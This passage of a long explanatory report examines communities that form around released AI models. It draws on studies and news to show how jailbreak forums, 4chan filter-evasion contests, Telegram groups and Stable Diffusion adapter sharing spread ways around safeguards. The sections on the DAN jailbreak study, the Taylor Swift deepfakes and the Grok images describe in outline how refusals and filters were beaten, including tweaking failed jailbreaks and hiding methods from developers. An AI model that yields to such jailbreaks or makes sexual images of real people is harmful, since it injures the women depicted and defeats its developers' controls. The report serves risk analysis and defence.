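# User communities that form around released AI models, and the risks they create

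## Released models, user communities and hazard lists

User communities are groups of people who interact repeatedly around an AI model and come to share objects, know-how and norms. They form after a company or laboratory releases a model to the public, often on forums, chat servers and file-sharing sites that the developer does not run. Members trade instructions for getting past a chatbot's restrictions, publish altered copies of a model, discuss life with a chatbot they regard as a partner, or write add-ons that give a model new abilities. Much of this activity is helpful, as members support one another, make art, do research and report security flaws. Some of it harms people, either in the group or far outside it. Developers publish accounts of the dangers they considered before a release, and the following sections use eight communities to test how much those accounts cover.

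### What a developer controls after release

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into text, an image or an action. Training sets the numbers. A released model is one that the public can use. The developer's control over it after release depends on where it runs.

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface without getting a copy of the model. Because every request passes through those computers, the developer can monitor use, block requests, close accounts, quickly replace the model with a revised version or withdraw it. But the developer cannot take back what users have saved, including instructions that worked, and users can try those instructions on another company's model.

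An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. OpenAI released two, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. Its help page directs users to Hugging Face, a website where people share models, and to guides for running gpt-oss on their own machines and training it further. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* warns that determined attackers could retrain the models to bypass their refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. *Beyond the binary*, a policy report from the Centre for Future Generations, says that open weights widen access and enable new research, but that nobody can contain such a model once it is released.

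The distinction matters more because open-weight models are capable. By late 2025, they trailed the leading closed models by less than a year, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025). The 2026 edition of the report, which IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarises, adds that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace.

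Safeguards are the training and filters a developer uses to try to make a model refuse harmful requests. Training shapes the model's own answers, while filters are separate programs that check its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model ignore its safeguards. Developers now combine several layers, from training to monitoring after release, so that a request that gets past one layer may fail at the next. But the International AI Safety Report describes tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got through about half of the time. Whoever runs an open-weight model can also leave out the outer layers, such as filters. OpenAI told businesses that adopt gpt-oss that they may need to build extra safeguards to match the protections around its hosted products.

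That leaves the model's safety training, which further training can undo. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write discharge letters in its house style. A hobbyist can use the same method to remove a model's refusals, producing what people call an uncensored model. Users can also alter a model with adapters (small files of changes added to a large model) or by merging (combining the parameters of several models without further training).

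Users can also change a chatbot's behaviour without altering its parameters. A page of written instructions, or just a long conversation, can get a chatbot to play a stable character, known as a persona. Companies write personas too. A chatbot that somebody uses as a friend or partner is a companion AI, whether or not anyone sold it as one.

When large developers release a model, they usually publish a system card or model card, which describes the model, the tests they ran and the risks they know of. OpenAI chose "model card" for gpt-oss because the models will be used in a wide range of systems, whereas its system cards cover products that come with OpenAI's own protections. These cards are probably the closest thing the industry has to a public list of hazards, though developers did not write them to be exhaustive.

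### What makes a community more than a number of users

Philosophers ask whether a social group is distinct from the collection of its members, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* treats as a prominent question in the field. The more practical point for the study of risk is that people who are in touch with one another can do things they could not do if each were alone with a chatbot.

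Suppose that 10,000 people try to get past a safeguard and that each has one chance in 10,000 of finding a way. If they work alone, on average one person ends up with a working method. If they share a forum, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%, and on success all 10,000 have the method. The expected number of people with a working method therefore rises from 1 to about 6,300, although nobody has become more skilled or more ill-intentioned. Real forums spread methods less completely, because many members never read the post and the developer's staff may read it and close the gap. Forums can also spread welcome discoveries in the same way, such as a security flaw that one user spots and others learn to avoid.

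Community members may share prompts, model files, character descriptions, add-ons or saved conversations, which they keep copying and improving. In *Ontological uncertainty and innovation*, a study of how new technologies and markets emerge, Lane and Maxfield (2005) defined a market system in terms of agents in "recurring patterns of interaction, organized around an evolving family of artifacts". Apart from the role of money in a market, this is close to a description of a hobby forum. Bonifati (2015) quotes the definition in *The implications of the concept of exaptation* while explaining how existing things acquire new uses.

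Users who gather around a released model soon divide the work. Lane, in *Complexity and Innovation Dynamics*, describes how organisations recruit participants, prepare them for particular roles and coordinate what they do. A forum can do all of this with hardly any formal structure. One member finds a trick, another tests it on each new version of the model, a third writes the beginner's guide and a moderator sorts the posts. Thanks, download counts and a good reputation give members a reason to do far more of this work than they need for themselves, so status directly affects how much a community produces.

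Community norms govern what members may post, whom they credit and which requests they refuse, and they can restrain harm as well as spread it. Some are written rules. Others are closer to the shared expressions and abbreviations that van der Leeuw (2019), in *Novelty, Invention, Change*, counts among the implicit conventions of a professional network, and newcomers learn them by reading. Old posts and pinned guides also preserve what the group has learned after members leave, and often after a model falls out of use. When a developer closes a loophole, a lone user has to start again, but forum members still have a record of earlier loopholes and how people found them.

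All of these features come in degrees. A popular chatbot may have a very large number of users on a given day, but they are mostly unaware of one another, so they are not a community.

### Hazards, harms and the completeness of a list

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and the harm is what actually happens to someone. In a pressure cooker, the hazard is hot steam under pressure and the harm is a scald. The steam is there every time someone cooks, but scalds are rare because the maker has put several safeguards between the steam and the cook.

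Hazard analysis is the systematic listing of hazards and their causes, usually before a system goes into use. Engineers analyzing a pressure cooker, for example, examine each part and each step of its use for what could go wrong. A bean skin may block the vent, the rubber seal may deteriorate, or a cook may force the lid open. The engineers choose a control for each hazard, such as a second valve, a replacement date for the seal, or a lock that holds until the pressure drops, and then test the controls.

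They can use this work to build what engineers call a safety case, an argument that the cooker is safe enough to sell because its hazards have been identified, each hazard has a control, and the controls passed their tests. The argument holds only if the list of hazards is complete. Suppose the engineers considered only water and stock, and a group of keen cooks starts sharing recipes for frying chicken in oil under pressure. The oil gets much hotter than the steam and softens the seal. The engineers' tests were sound and are still valid for water and stock, but they didn't cover hot oil.

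Total risk is R = Σ pᵢsᵢ + U, where pᵢ is the probability that listed hazard i leads to harm, sᵢ is the severity of that harm, and U is the risk from everything missing from the list. Controls on the listed hazards reduce the sum, and tests show by how much, but neither measures U. Anyone who argues for safety from the sum alone is therefore assuming that U is small. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) identifies a similar gap in the international standards, which define risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". It interprets this definition as covering known events whose occurrence or consequences are uncertain, but not unknown unknowns, where even the nature of the event is uncertain.

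A hazard list can use one broad entry for many causes, provided that the control acts on something all the causes have in common. A pressure cooker's second valve releases steam whether a bean skin or a grain of barley has blocked the vent, so the list does not need to name each blockage. The valve does not help, however, when hot oil has softened the seal. Broad entries in AI documents should be checked in the same way. "Misuse" covers nearly anything a person might do with a chatbot on purpose, so it does not point to any particular control.

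### Truth, semantic and ontological uncertainty

A careful team can leave a hazard off its list for different reasons, and Lane and Maxfield's distinction between truth, semantic and ontological uncertainty helps to tell those reasons apart.

In Lane's account, people face truth uncertainty when they can list a logically complete set of consequences but do not know which will occur. For example, a developer may not know whether a new version of a chatbot will give a wrong maximum dose of paracetamol more than once in a thousand answers. The developer can state both possible outcomes in advance, and a large enough test will largely determine which is true.

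Semantic uncertainty is uncertainty about what a proposition means. One example is the claim that a chatbot makes some of its users dependent. A developer and a user may agree on every fact: two hours of use each evening, a goodnight message, low spirits when the service is down. They may still disagree about whether this is dependence, company or a habit like listening to the radio, and measuring the use more precisely will not settle the disagreement. Discussion may not settle it quickly either. Lane observes that when people explore such a disagreement, their uncertainty typically grows at first, because it spreads to other ideas they had linked to the disputed one.

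Ontological uncertainty is uncertainty about which entities and interactions will exist. On Lane's account, people who face it do not know who will influence the effects of their actions, or by what criteria those others will judge the effects, because both are still taking shape. They cannot list the possible consequences, let alone assign probabilities to them. For example, a company might release a chatbot that remembers past conversations and lets users export the memory as a file. A year later, a few hundred users might have a custom of passing long-running characters on to friends. Volunteers might repair characters that an update has garbled, and the group might judge each update by whether inherited characters survive it. Before release, the company could not have estimated how many repairers an update would drive to despair, because there were no repairers and nobody yet judged updates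 that way.

Somebody could have imagined all this, since the example is itself imagined, so ontological uncertainty does not make every new group impossible to foresee. Imagination can add entries to a list, but it cannot show that the list is complete. Records of past use cannot show this either because, as *Ontological Expansion* (2019) points out, people have data only about things that already exist.

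Engineers also use the term "ontological uncertainty", but as part of a different three-way scheme. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) sets out the usual version: aleatory uncertainty is variation that the analyst treats as irreducible, epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data or better measurement could shrink, and ontological uncertainty is doubt about whether the analyst has the right variables and categories. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023), a paper on automated driving, illustrates ontological uncertainty with a toy universe. The analyst's model has two planets and fits all past experience, but the universe may contain something the model leaves out, such as a third planet. That planet would already exist, and a better telescope could find it, whereas the repairers of chatbot characters did not yet exist. A hazard list would therefore have to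 cover more under Lane and Maxfield's notion of ontological uncertainty than under the engineers'. Lane and Maxfield's truth uncertainty includes both the aleatory and the epistemic kind, and their semantic uncertainty has no clear counterpart in the engineering scheme.

The types of uncertainty are hard to separate in practice. The *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* concedes that the line between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred, and suggests asking, as a rule of thumb, whether the model is inaccurate (epistemic) or wrong (ontological). Lane and Maxfield go further in a passage reproduced in Microsoft's blog post *Ontological Uncertainty and Innovation*. They argue that efforts to resolve semantic and ontological uncertainty bring up more entities and ideas that people must then interpret. For example, a dispute over the meaning of "dependence" may create a new group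 if the people who reject the word found their own forum.

### The three questions

The same questions apply to every case. Before the model's release, had anyone listed:

- the kind of harm that followed?
- the group that would cause or suffer it?
- the route by which it would spread?

"Anyone" includes outside researchers, journalists and users as well as the developer, because a warning from any of them shows that the hazard could have been listed.

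In an invented example, a developer's system card warns that its chatbot may give wrong advice about medicines, and the developer checks the chatbot's answers to several thousand medical questions before release. Later, some people with diabetes write instructions that turn the chatbot into a "night nurse" and share them on a forum. Insulin where they live comes at 40 units per millilitre, so the instructions have the chatbot assume that strength and give each dose in millilitres. For 10 units it answers 0.25 ml, which is correct. Volunteers then translate the instructions for a country where insulin comes at 100 units per millilitre, and nobody notices the assumption. A reader there who needs 10 units draws up 0.25 ml and injects 25 units.

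The developer had listed the harm, an injury from a wrong dose, but had considered only individual patients asking questions, not a group that maintains and translates shared instructions. It also hadn't listed the route to the harm, a text that was correct where its authors lived but dangerous where its readers lived. Omitting the route did the most damage because a simple control would have worked there. The chatbot could have asked which strength was printed on the vial. More tests of single questions would have made the developer more confident without making this reader any safer.

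Each of the eight cases ends by answering the three questions. Some answers are "partly", because a developer that wrote "vulnerable users" in a system card did list something, even if the phrase would not have helped its staff recognise the group that later formed.

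## Forums that share ways around chatbot and image-generator safeguards

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and people were soon posting screenshots of answers it was meant to refuse to give. Some of them continued, and others joined them on Reddit, Twitter (now X) and Discord, a chat service divided into separate servers, to copy, test and improve the methods they had found. Similar groups later formed around image generators. These groups did much more harm to outsiders than the chatbot groups did, and most of the people harmed were women whose faces the members used.

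### Who posts the jailbreaks

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed count of jailbreak prompts from the early period. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts (the written inputs users give a model) shared between December 2022 and December 2023 in 14 places, including three Reddit forums, six Discord servers and three websites. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly based on users' labels. The rest were ordinary prompts, such as instructions for making a chatbot act as a translator, and several of the forums carried both kinds.

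The 131 "jailbreak communities" in Shen and colleagues' study are clusters of similar texts, not necessarily groups of people. The researchers measured how closely the wording of each jailbreak matched that of every other, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to sort the linked texts into clusters. One person's jailbreaks could fall into several clusters, and two strangers who had copied the same original would have their texts placed in the same one. The user communities in this case are the forums and servers where people share jailbreaks.

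The clusters still show how jailbreaks were copied. About nine in ten held fewer than nine jailbreaks, and a typical small cluster involved two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger ones lasted 208 days on average and involved 24 accounts across seven sources. Shen and colleagues suggest that members keep copying and varying the jailbreaks that work, and that the others soon disappear.

Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, most did so only once, but 28 refined theirs for more than 100 days and shared about nine each.

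| Accounts | Number | Share of the 803 accounts | Jailbreaks (approximate) | Share of the 1,405 jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted once | 632 | 79% | 632 | 45% |
| Active for over 100 days | 28 | 3.5% | 252 | 18% |
| All others | 143 | 18% | 440 | 31% |
| No account recorded | – | – | 81 | 6% |

The table's figures are based on the assumption that each one-time poster shared a single jailbreak, with the rest attributed to the "others". By this estimate, 28 accounts, about 3.5% of the total, supplied about 18% of the jailbreaks. Closing those accounts would have left more than four-fifths of the jailbreaks in place, so the group did not depend on a few experts for most of them.

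The jailbreak-sharing community may have depended on its most active accounts for continuity. The busiest account, on Discord, posted 36 jailbreaks across three servers over 250 days. Its owner discussed strategy with other users and quickly transferred jailbreaks from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to GPT-4 and Google's Bard, so developers of new models faced people who had already practised on earlier ones.

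Far more people read jailbreaks on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak than wrote them. When Shen and colleagues studied the forum, it had about 13,500 member accounts, and they found jailbreaks from 183 of them, or 1.4%. Writing a jailbreak does not seem to take unusual skill. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analysed more than two million conversations, some from dedicated jailbreaking communities, and did not find jailbreak attempts significantly more complex than ordinary conversations.

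### How well the shared jailbreaks worked

Shen and colleagues tested the jailbreaks on questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. With jailbreaks, GPT-3.5 gave a usable answer 69% of the time on average, but it already answered 41% of the questions without them. It answered nearly every question about political lobbying, for example, so jailbreaks could add little there. They made the most difference where the model usually refused. For questions about illegal activity, they raised the rate of usable answers from 5% to 52%. These figures do not measure how often anyone acted on the answers.

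Updates to GPT-3.5 gave only partial protection. The same jailbreaks did almost as well on the June 2023 version as on the March version, but their average success rate fell to 10% on the November version. The November model refused to do even a simple sum when the request included one of the failed jailbreaks, so the researchers suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard against the jailbreaks themselves. They then altered the old texts slightly and raised the success rate of the best one from 48% to as much as 86%. The changes took fewer than ten tries on average, which one person can manage in an evening and then share with a whole forum.

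Members also learned to hide their methods from developers. Jailbreaks generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites about 23 days later, but one family of jailbreaks that began on Discord took 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found Discord members explicitly asking one another to keep it off public sites to avoid detection, because they had worked out that a jailbreak lasts longer when the developer cannot see it.

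### Curiosity, fun and the question of malice

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 early enthusiasts in December 2022 and January 2023 about why they jailbroke models. They began with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The sample included professors, security testers, students, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men, partly because only four of the twelve non-male practitioners they approached agreed to take part.

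Most of them did it in their own time because they were curious or found it fun. Many were also worried about what could go wrong, and one wanted to show that OpenAI did not have its models under control. Others hoped it would lead to a job. Many mentioned the credit they got from others online, and one recalled a comic rewrite of a pop song that about 100,000 people saw.

Members of the group gave each other ideas as well as praise. One participant described a core of perhaps a dozen people on Twitter who picked up each other's experiments and varied them. Members were careful to credit each other, and a blogger who had collected many examples insisted that other people had found most of them. They kept records less carefully, leaving what they learned scattered across screenshots, private notes and chat channels, so the people who organized it into a public collection became important to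 everyone else.

Inie and colleagues used these interviews to define "LLM red teaming". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind a chatbot, and "red teaming" is a military term for playing the enemy to find one's own side's weaknesses. The researchers describe this activity as non-malicious work, done by hand, that seeks out limits, depends on a team effort and calls for an "alchemist mindset", meaning a readiness to mix things without knowing why they work.

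The "non-malicious" part of the finding is based on what participants said about themselves. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people would be unlikely to confess to crimes in an interview, and they recruited from those who shared their work openly. The finding is good evidence that a well-meaning community existed, but it does not show how much of the whole that community made up, and it does not cover people who would never have agreed to a video call.

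Another of their distinctions, between the person who prompts the model and the person affected by the result, may be more useful for studying harm. One participant said nobody need care much if someone tricks a private chatbot into being rude and nobody else sees it. It matters once the output reaches other people. A developer can sometimes tell from a request whether it involves a third party, for example because it includes someone's photograph, but will rarely learn whether the user means well.

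### The 4chan contests

4chan is an anonymous message board with a long record of hate speech. In October 2023, its users started making images with Bing Image Creator, a free Microsoft service that had moved the week before to DALL-E 3, then OpenAI's newest image model. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* describes how they used it to make antisemitic caricatures and other racist propaganda. In the first days of October, 254 posts on one 4chan board linked to the service.

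Members discussed how the AI tool's moderation worked and how to get past it. They also circulated a guide to making AI propaganda, which was uploaded several times to file-sharing sites. It compared good and bad examples and advised makers to be funny, provocative and easy to understand. The guide spread to another message board, 8kun, and a white supremacist writer promoted it on a personal website.

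The forum's skill at evading filters was probably not decisive at this stage. Bellingcat's reporters got past the filters easily, and three rival image generators accepted a test request that Microsoft's filters should have stopped. The reporters found that DALL-E 3 differed mainly in its ability to follow complicated instructions that the others could not follow. The forum added an audience and shared advice on making the images persuasive.

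By the start of 2024, some 4chan users had made a game of evading image-generator safeguards. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found a thread that encouraged members to get sexual images of famous women out of DALL-E, Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator. According to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*, users had held daily competitions for weeks to find wording that would pass the filters. The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024) reports that members asked each other for tips, complimented the results and requested the prompts that produced them. One complained that an attempt had produced a celebrity in a swimsuit rather than naked.

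The first explicit image of the singer Taylor Swift appeared in the thread on 6 January 2024. Such images reached Telegram, a messaging app with large public and private groups, on 17 January and X the next day. The New York Times reported that people viewed them millions of times. X then blocked searches for Swift's name for several days while it removed the pictures.

Swift's fans flooded X with other posts to bury the images, but most targets have no such following. Graphika analyst Cristina López G. said in CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* that Swift was not the public figure this group targeted most often. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a more recent study of 4chan, describes how downloadable image models helped the targeting spread from celebrities to ordinary people.

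It is less clear which product made the Swift images. OpenAI told CBS News that they had not come from ChatGPT or OpenAI's API. Microsoft said that it was still investigating and had strengthened its safety systems. Both statements can be true, because Microsoft ran DALL-E 3 in its own products, and OpenAI had told Bellingcat in October that Microsoft used its own protections there. Even if a company's own filters work, a model it licenses to another company can therefore still be misused through that company's service.

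The contests fit most of Inie and colleagues' definition of red teaming. The players looked for limits, worked by hand and by trial and error, built on one another's results and, according to Graphika, were motivated by the challenge. They fail only the condition that red teaming be non-malicious, and some players might have denied any malice and called it a joke. It seems better to treat "non-malicious" as a description of the 28 people interviewed than as a feature of jailbreaking communities. The contests are easy to classify by who is subject to the result, because every winning entry depicted a real woman.

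### Why a new filter becomes the next puzzle

Safeguards usually work by making misuse harder. A good filter makes a forbidden picture more trouble to get than it is worth to the person who wants it. But people who compete to beat a filter also want recognition, and they get more of it when the filter is hard to beat.

Suppose a forum member values a picture at 3 units and getting it past a weak filter takes 2 units of effort, so the member tries. If a stricter filter raises the effort to 5, a member who only wants the picture gives up. Now suppose the member also values recognition, at 1 unit for beating the weak filter and 4 for beating the strict one. The reward for beating the strict filter is then 3 + 4 = 7, which exceeds the effort of 5, so the member still tries. The net gain is 2 units, the same as under the weak filter (3 + 1 − 2), so the stricter filter does not reduce the incentive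 to try. If recognition rose by more than the effort did, the stricter filter would attract more attempts.

López G. similarly told The New York Times that members of the 4chan group saw new restrictions as one more obstacle to defeat. This is an analyst's interpretation of what members wrote. Counting participants before and after a filter change would test the claim better.

Players in a contest also have practical advantages over people who misuse a model alone. Refusals arrive within seconds and carry no penalty, so players can learn from each attempt. Only one player needs to succeed, because the others can then share the winning picture without repeating the method. Fixing the filter later does not remove the picture from circulation.

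Stricter filters still do some good. The recognition a player can earn is limited, so if a filter raises the effort to 10 while recognition stays at 4, the player in the example stops. One 4chan user in Bellingcat's reporting lamented how "censored" the rival generator Midjourney had become, which is a hint of this effect. But players who give up on one product can move to another, including downloadable models with no outer filters.

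Developers may do better to discourage users from treating filter evasion as a game, as well as improving the filter itself. Microsoft warns that it may block repeat offenders, which limits how often users can try without risking their access. Forum moderators can remove the threads where users are praised for getting past the filter. 4chan lacked this second control because its sitewide rules did not specifically prohibit explicit AI images of real adults.

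### The ban on r/ChatGPTJailbreak

Most jailbreaking forums are tamer than 4chan, and some grew very large. By December 2025, r/ChatGPTJailbreak had more than 229,000 users, about 17 times as many as in 2023, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), a small technology news site. Reddit banned it that month, and members said they received no warning. The ban notice cited Reddit's Rule 8, which PiunikaWeb says prohibits interfering with normal use of the site.

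A WIRED investigation, summarised in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) in the Kenyan newspaper The Star, points to a more specific reason. Reddit users had been trading ways to make Google's Gemini alter photographs of clothed women. One posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and another replied with the altered image. Reddit removed both posts after WIRED reported them. A spokesperson said that the company's rules forbid intimate images made without consent and that it had already banned the forum. Mwende does not name the forum, but it was very probably r/ChatGPTJailbreak.

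The sari exchange also shows how a forum can extend misuse to people who never learn a jailbreak. The person who asked for the picture did not have to get past a safeguard, because somebody else did it as a favour. Counting only the people who know a working jailbreak, as in the example of the 10,000 forum members, therefore underestimates how many people can benefit from one.

Some members went to Discord servers after the ban, PiunikaWeb reported, and others moved their prompts to decentralised platforms, where no single owner can delete them. Open Measures, a company that monitors fringe platforms, found jailbreakers mainly on 4chan, Discord and Telegram, according to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*. The jailbreakers Open Measures studied included criminals with something to sell, so they differ as a group from Reddit's hobbyists. People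 who build character chatbots also swap jailbreaks.

Communities that make and trade abusive sexual images are particularly hard to remove from Telegram. ISD's *Telegram channels a key part of nonconsensual imagery ecosystem* (2026) describes Telegram channels as the centre of a wider trade in intimate images, where users share tips and escape the controls of larger platforms. The Centre for Information Resilience, which investigates online abuse, examined automated Telegram accounts that make sexual deepfakes for customers. In *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*, it explains that closing one account achieves little because the customers, the money and the computers that make the images are often elsewhere.

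### The Grok images

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X that replies to users in public. In late December 2025, users began to flood that account with requests to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in sexual poses. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, based on separate estimates by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

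Other counts vary with what the researchers looked for and when. A company that makes AI-detection software gave a "conservative" estimate of about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator, a publication on digital deception. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted a broader category of "nudifying" or sexually suggestive images and found about 6,700 an hour during 24 hours in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). At that rate Grok would have reached 1.8 million in about 11 days, so the two larger figures are at least compatible.

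Some of the images showed minors. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, reported that people had also used the separate Grok app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

404 Media (2026), a technology news outlet, described the episode as part of a pattern of abuse that went back years. Its reporter Emanuel Maiberg had followed a Telegram group whose members find ways around the safeguards of image generators for a couple of years. *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok*, a Pixel Envy blog post that quotes Maiberg's report, notes that they do this mostly to harass and abuse women. In Maiberg's view, anyone who offers an image generator has to expect such images, though some companies prevent more of the abuse than others.

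Pixel Envy objects to the phrase "cost of doing business" because the company chose the design. Grok accepted open-ended requests and, on X, published the results by default. The scale of the episode supports this objection. Most of the people who wrote to Grok on X probably didn't need a secret Telegram group, because the public replies let them see which requests had worked and copy them, as a forum would. The Telegram group matters more to the later period, when plain requests no longer worked.

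In December 2025, X announced new terms of service, effective 15 January 2026, that forbid users to jailbreak its AI. This ban does not cover requests that the safeguards let through. On 3 January, X also warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

The Conger article entered the record of a US House of Representatives committee in February 2026, and by July a lawsuit accused Grok of creating sexual deepfakes of children. That month, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, could still get prohibited images out of Grok. When Axios tried the same prompt, Grok refused repeatedly. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. If so, Grok may refuse a reporter who tries a few times but still produce prohibited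 images for a group that tries thousands of times.

### What developers gain from these groups

Mindgard's work is one example of the good that jailbreaking can do, and early hobbyists did something similar for free. Inie and colleagues found that a few enthusiasts' collections of jailbreaks became a resource for model developers, who badly needed testers. One professional tester said their team had started by doing what Twitter users had been doing for months. Participants in the study worried about weaknesses that later users might meet by accident, such as a children's story website that an outsider could make show violent pictures. One participant explained that flaw to a friend, who tried it and found that it worked.

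Open sharing also helps developers, because they can read the forums. OpenAI's November 2023 update stopped most of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues had found in public sources. Developers who press platforms to close such forums may lose early warning of new jailbreaks, as members move to private servers where people ask one another to keep quiet.

The argument for posting jailbreaks publicly depends on how quickly developers respond. One of the most effective jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues studied had been online for more than 240 days, where anyone could use it. They reported their findings to five organisations, and only one had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted their paper. Reporting a jailbreak privately gives the developer the same information as posting it and gives less to people who would misuse it, provided that someone at the company reads the report.

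The argument that these forums help developers find flaws is weakest for sexual images of real people. A hobbyist who gets a chatbot to produce prohibited text can report the flaw before anyone is hurt, but a 4chan user who posts a sexual image of an actress has already hurt her, even if the developer learns from it. Professional testers can look for the same flaw using invented faces.

### What was listed beforehand

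OpenAI had already listed this kind of harm. When it announced ChatGPT, it warned that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions and that its filter would miss some unsafe content. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it acknowledged that jailbreaks still existed and said that developers should monitor for abuse. Bellingcat found that OpenAI's website listed limits for DALL-E 3 on graphic sexual and violent content, some hate symbols and requests for public figures by name. These limits cover nearly everything that the 4chan users went on to make. Fake pornography of real women had also been a known problem since at least 2017.

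The kinds of people who get around safeguards had been partly identified before ChatGPT came out, and more fully before each later release. ChatGPT's developers had precedents in the people who unlocked early iPhones and those who cracked copy protection on games as a hobby, both of which Inie and colleagues mention. By the time DALL-E 3 came out, r/ChatGPTJailbreak had been trading jailbreaks in public for about eight months. By the time of the Grok episode, a journalist had spent a couple of years watching a group that made abusive images, so no developer could have called that group unforeseeable.

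This risk had been partly identified by the time DALL-E 3 was released. Jailbreak forums had already shown that users would pool their methods, and OpenAI's own list included "jailbreak". But the measures that Bellingcat describes act on one request or one image at a time. None of them deals with groups that treat refusals as a challenge, or with images that users have already posted to Telegram and X. On X, there were even fewer steps between generating an image and publishing it, because the company that ran the image generator also published its output.

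## Stable Diffusion users and the market for deepfake adapters

In August 2022, the start-up Stability AI and its research partners released Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that turns written descriptions into pictures. Players in the 4chan contests had to get every picture past a company's filters, but anyone who downloaded Stable Diffusion could switch its filter off and train the model further. By January 2025, users had published more than 220,000 adapters on one website, Civitai. About 15% of these reproduce a real person's likeness, nearly always a woman's.

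### The release and its model card

Stability AI gave Stable Diffusion to researchers first. The company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reported that more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day, and that the company looked forward to "the open ecosystem that will emerge". The model leaked before its public release, according to the technology site ActuIA, and 4chan users made naked pictures of celebrities with it. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (18 August 2022) noted that the model lacked the filters that kept OpenAI's DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures.

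Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with a licence that made users responsible for using it ethically and legally, and with a safety classifier, a program that checks finished pictures and removes unwanted ones. The company's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* told users that they could readily adjust the classifier. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, argue that neither control was a real barrier, because users could easily disable the classifier and nobody could enforce the licence on users' own computers. Stable Diffusion's training pictures also included pornography, which OpenAI had filtered out of DALL-E 2's training data. OpenAI also blocked celebrity names and kept the model on its own computers. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of specific people.

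CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, from the university group that helped develop the model, lists "impersonating individuals without their consent" as misuse. The next entry, "sexual content without consent of the people who might see it", covers viewers who come across pornography unwillingly, but not the person in the picture. If a man makes a sexual image of a colleague for his own use, that entry does not apply, because everyone who sees the image has consented. Only the entry on impersonation might cover her, and it does not mention sex.

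According to a note on the Stable Diffusion card, the developers took this list from the card of another image generator, DALL·E Mini. Hugging Face hosts a copy of the card for version 1.4, the version released to the public, and it contains the same list. The v1-3 card also warned that the training data contained adult material and that the model was unfit for use in products without further safety mechanisms. It described the model as intended for research only, although the public licence allowed commercial use.

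### How an adapter works

An image model stores most of its parameters in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose one of them, W, has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Ordinary fine-tuning may change all 1,000,000 entries. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices: B, with 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A, with 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying them gives another table of 1,000 by 1,000, so the adapted model can use

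W′ = W + BA.

The adapter file contains only B and A, which hold 8,000 numbers each, for a total of 16,000, or 1.6% of a million. The number 8 is the adapter's rank.

Storing fewer numbers means that the entries of BA cannot vary freely. At rank 1, for example, B might be the column (1, 2, 0) and A the row (3, 0, 1). Their product has the rows (3, 0, 1), (6, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0). Six numbers determine all nine entries, but every row must be a multiple of A. At rank 8, each row of BA is a weighted sum of the eight rows of A. This is far too restrictive for training an image model from scratch, but it is often enough to add a painting style, a cartoon character or a face to a model that already draws well.

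Small files make a sharing site practical. Stability AI described the whole model as a file of a few gigabytes. If a four-gigabyte model shrank in the same proportion as W, its adapter would take up 64 megabytes. A hundred thousand adapters would then take up 6.4 terabytes, compared with 400 terabytes for as many full copies, and would fit on one large hard disk. A hobbyist can therefore keep a copy of much of a site's collection, so adapters can survive after the site deletes them.

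Because an adapter is added to the model's weights, users can combine several at once. A website's moderators, reviewing each file separately, may find nothing wrong with one adapter for a face and another for a pose, and they cannot see what someone makes with both on their own computer.

### Civitai

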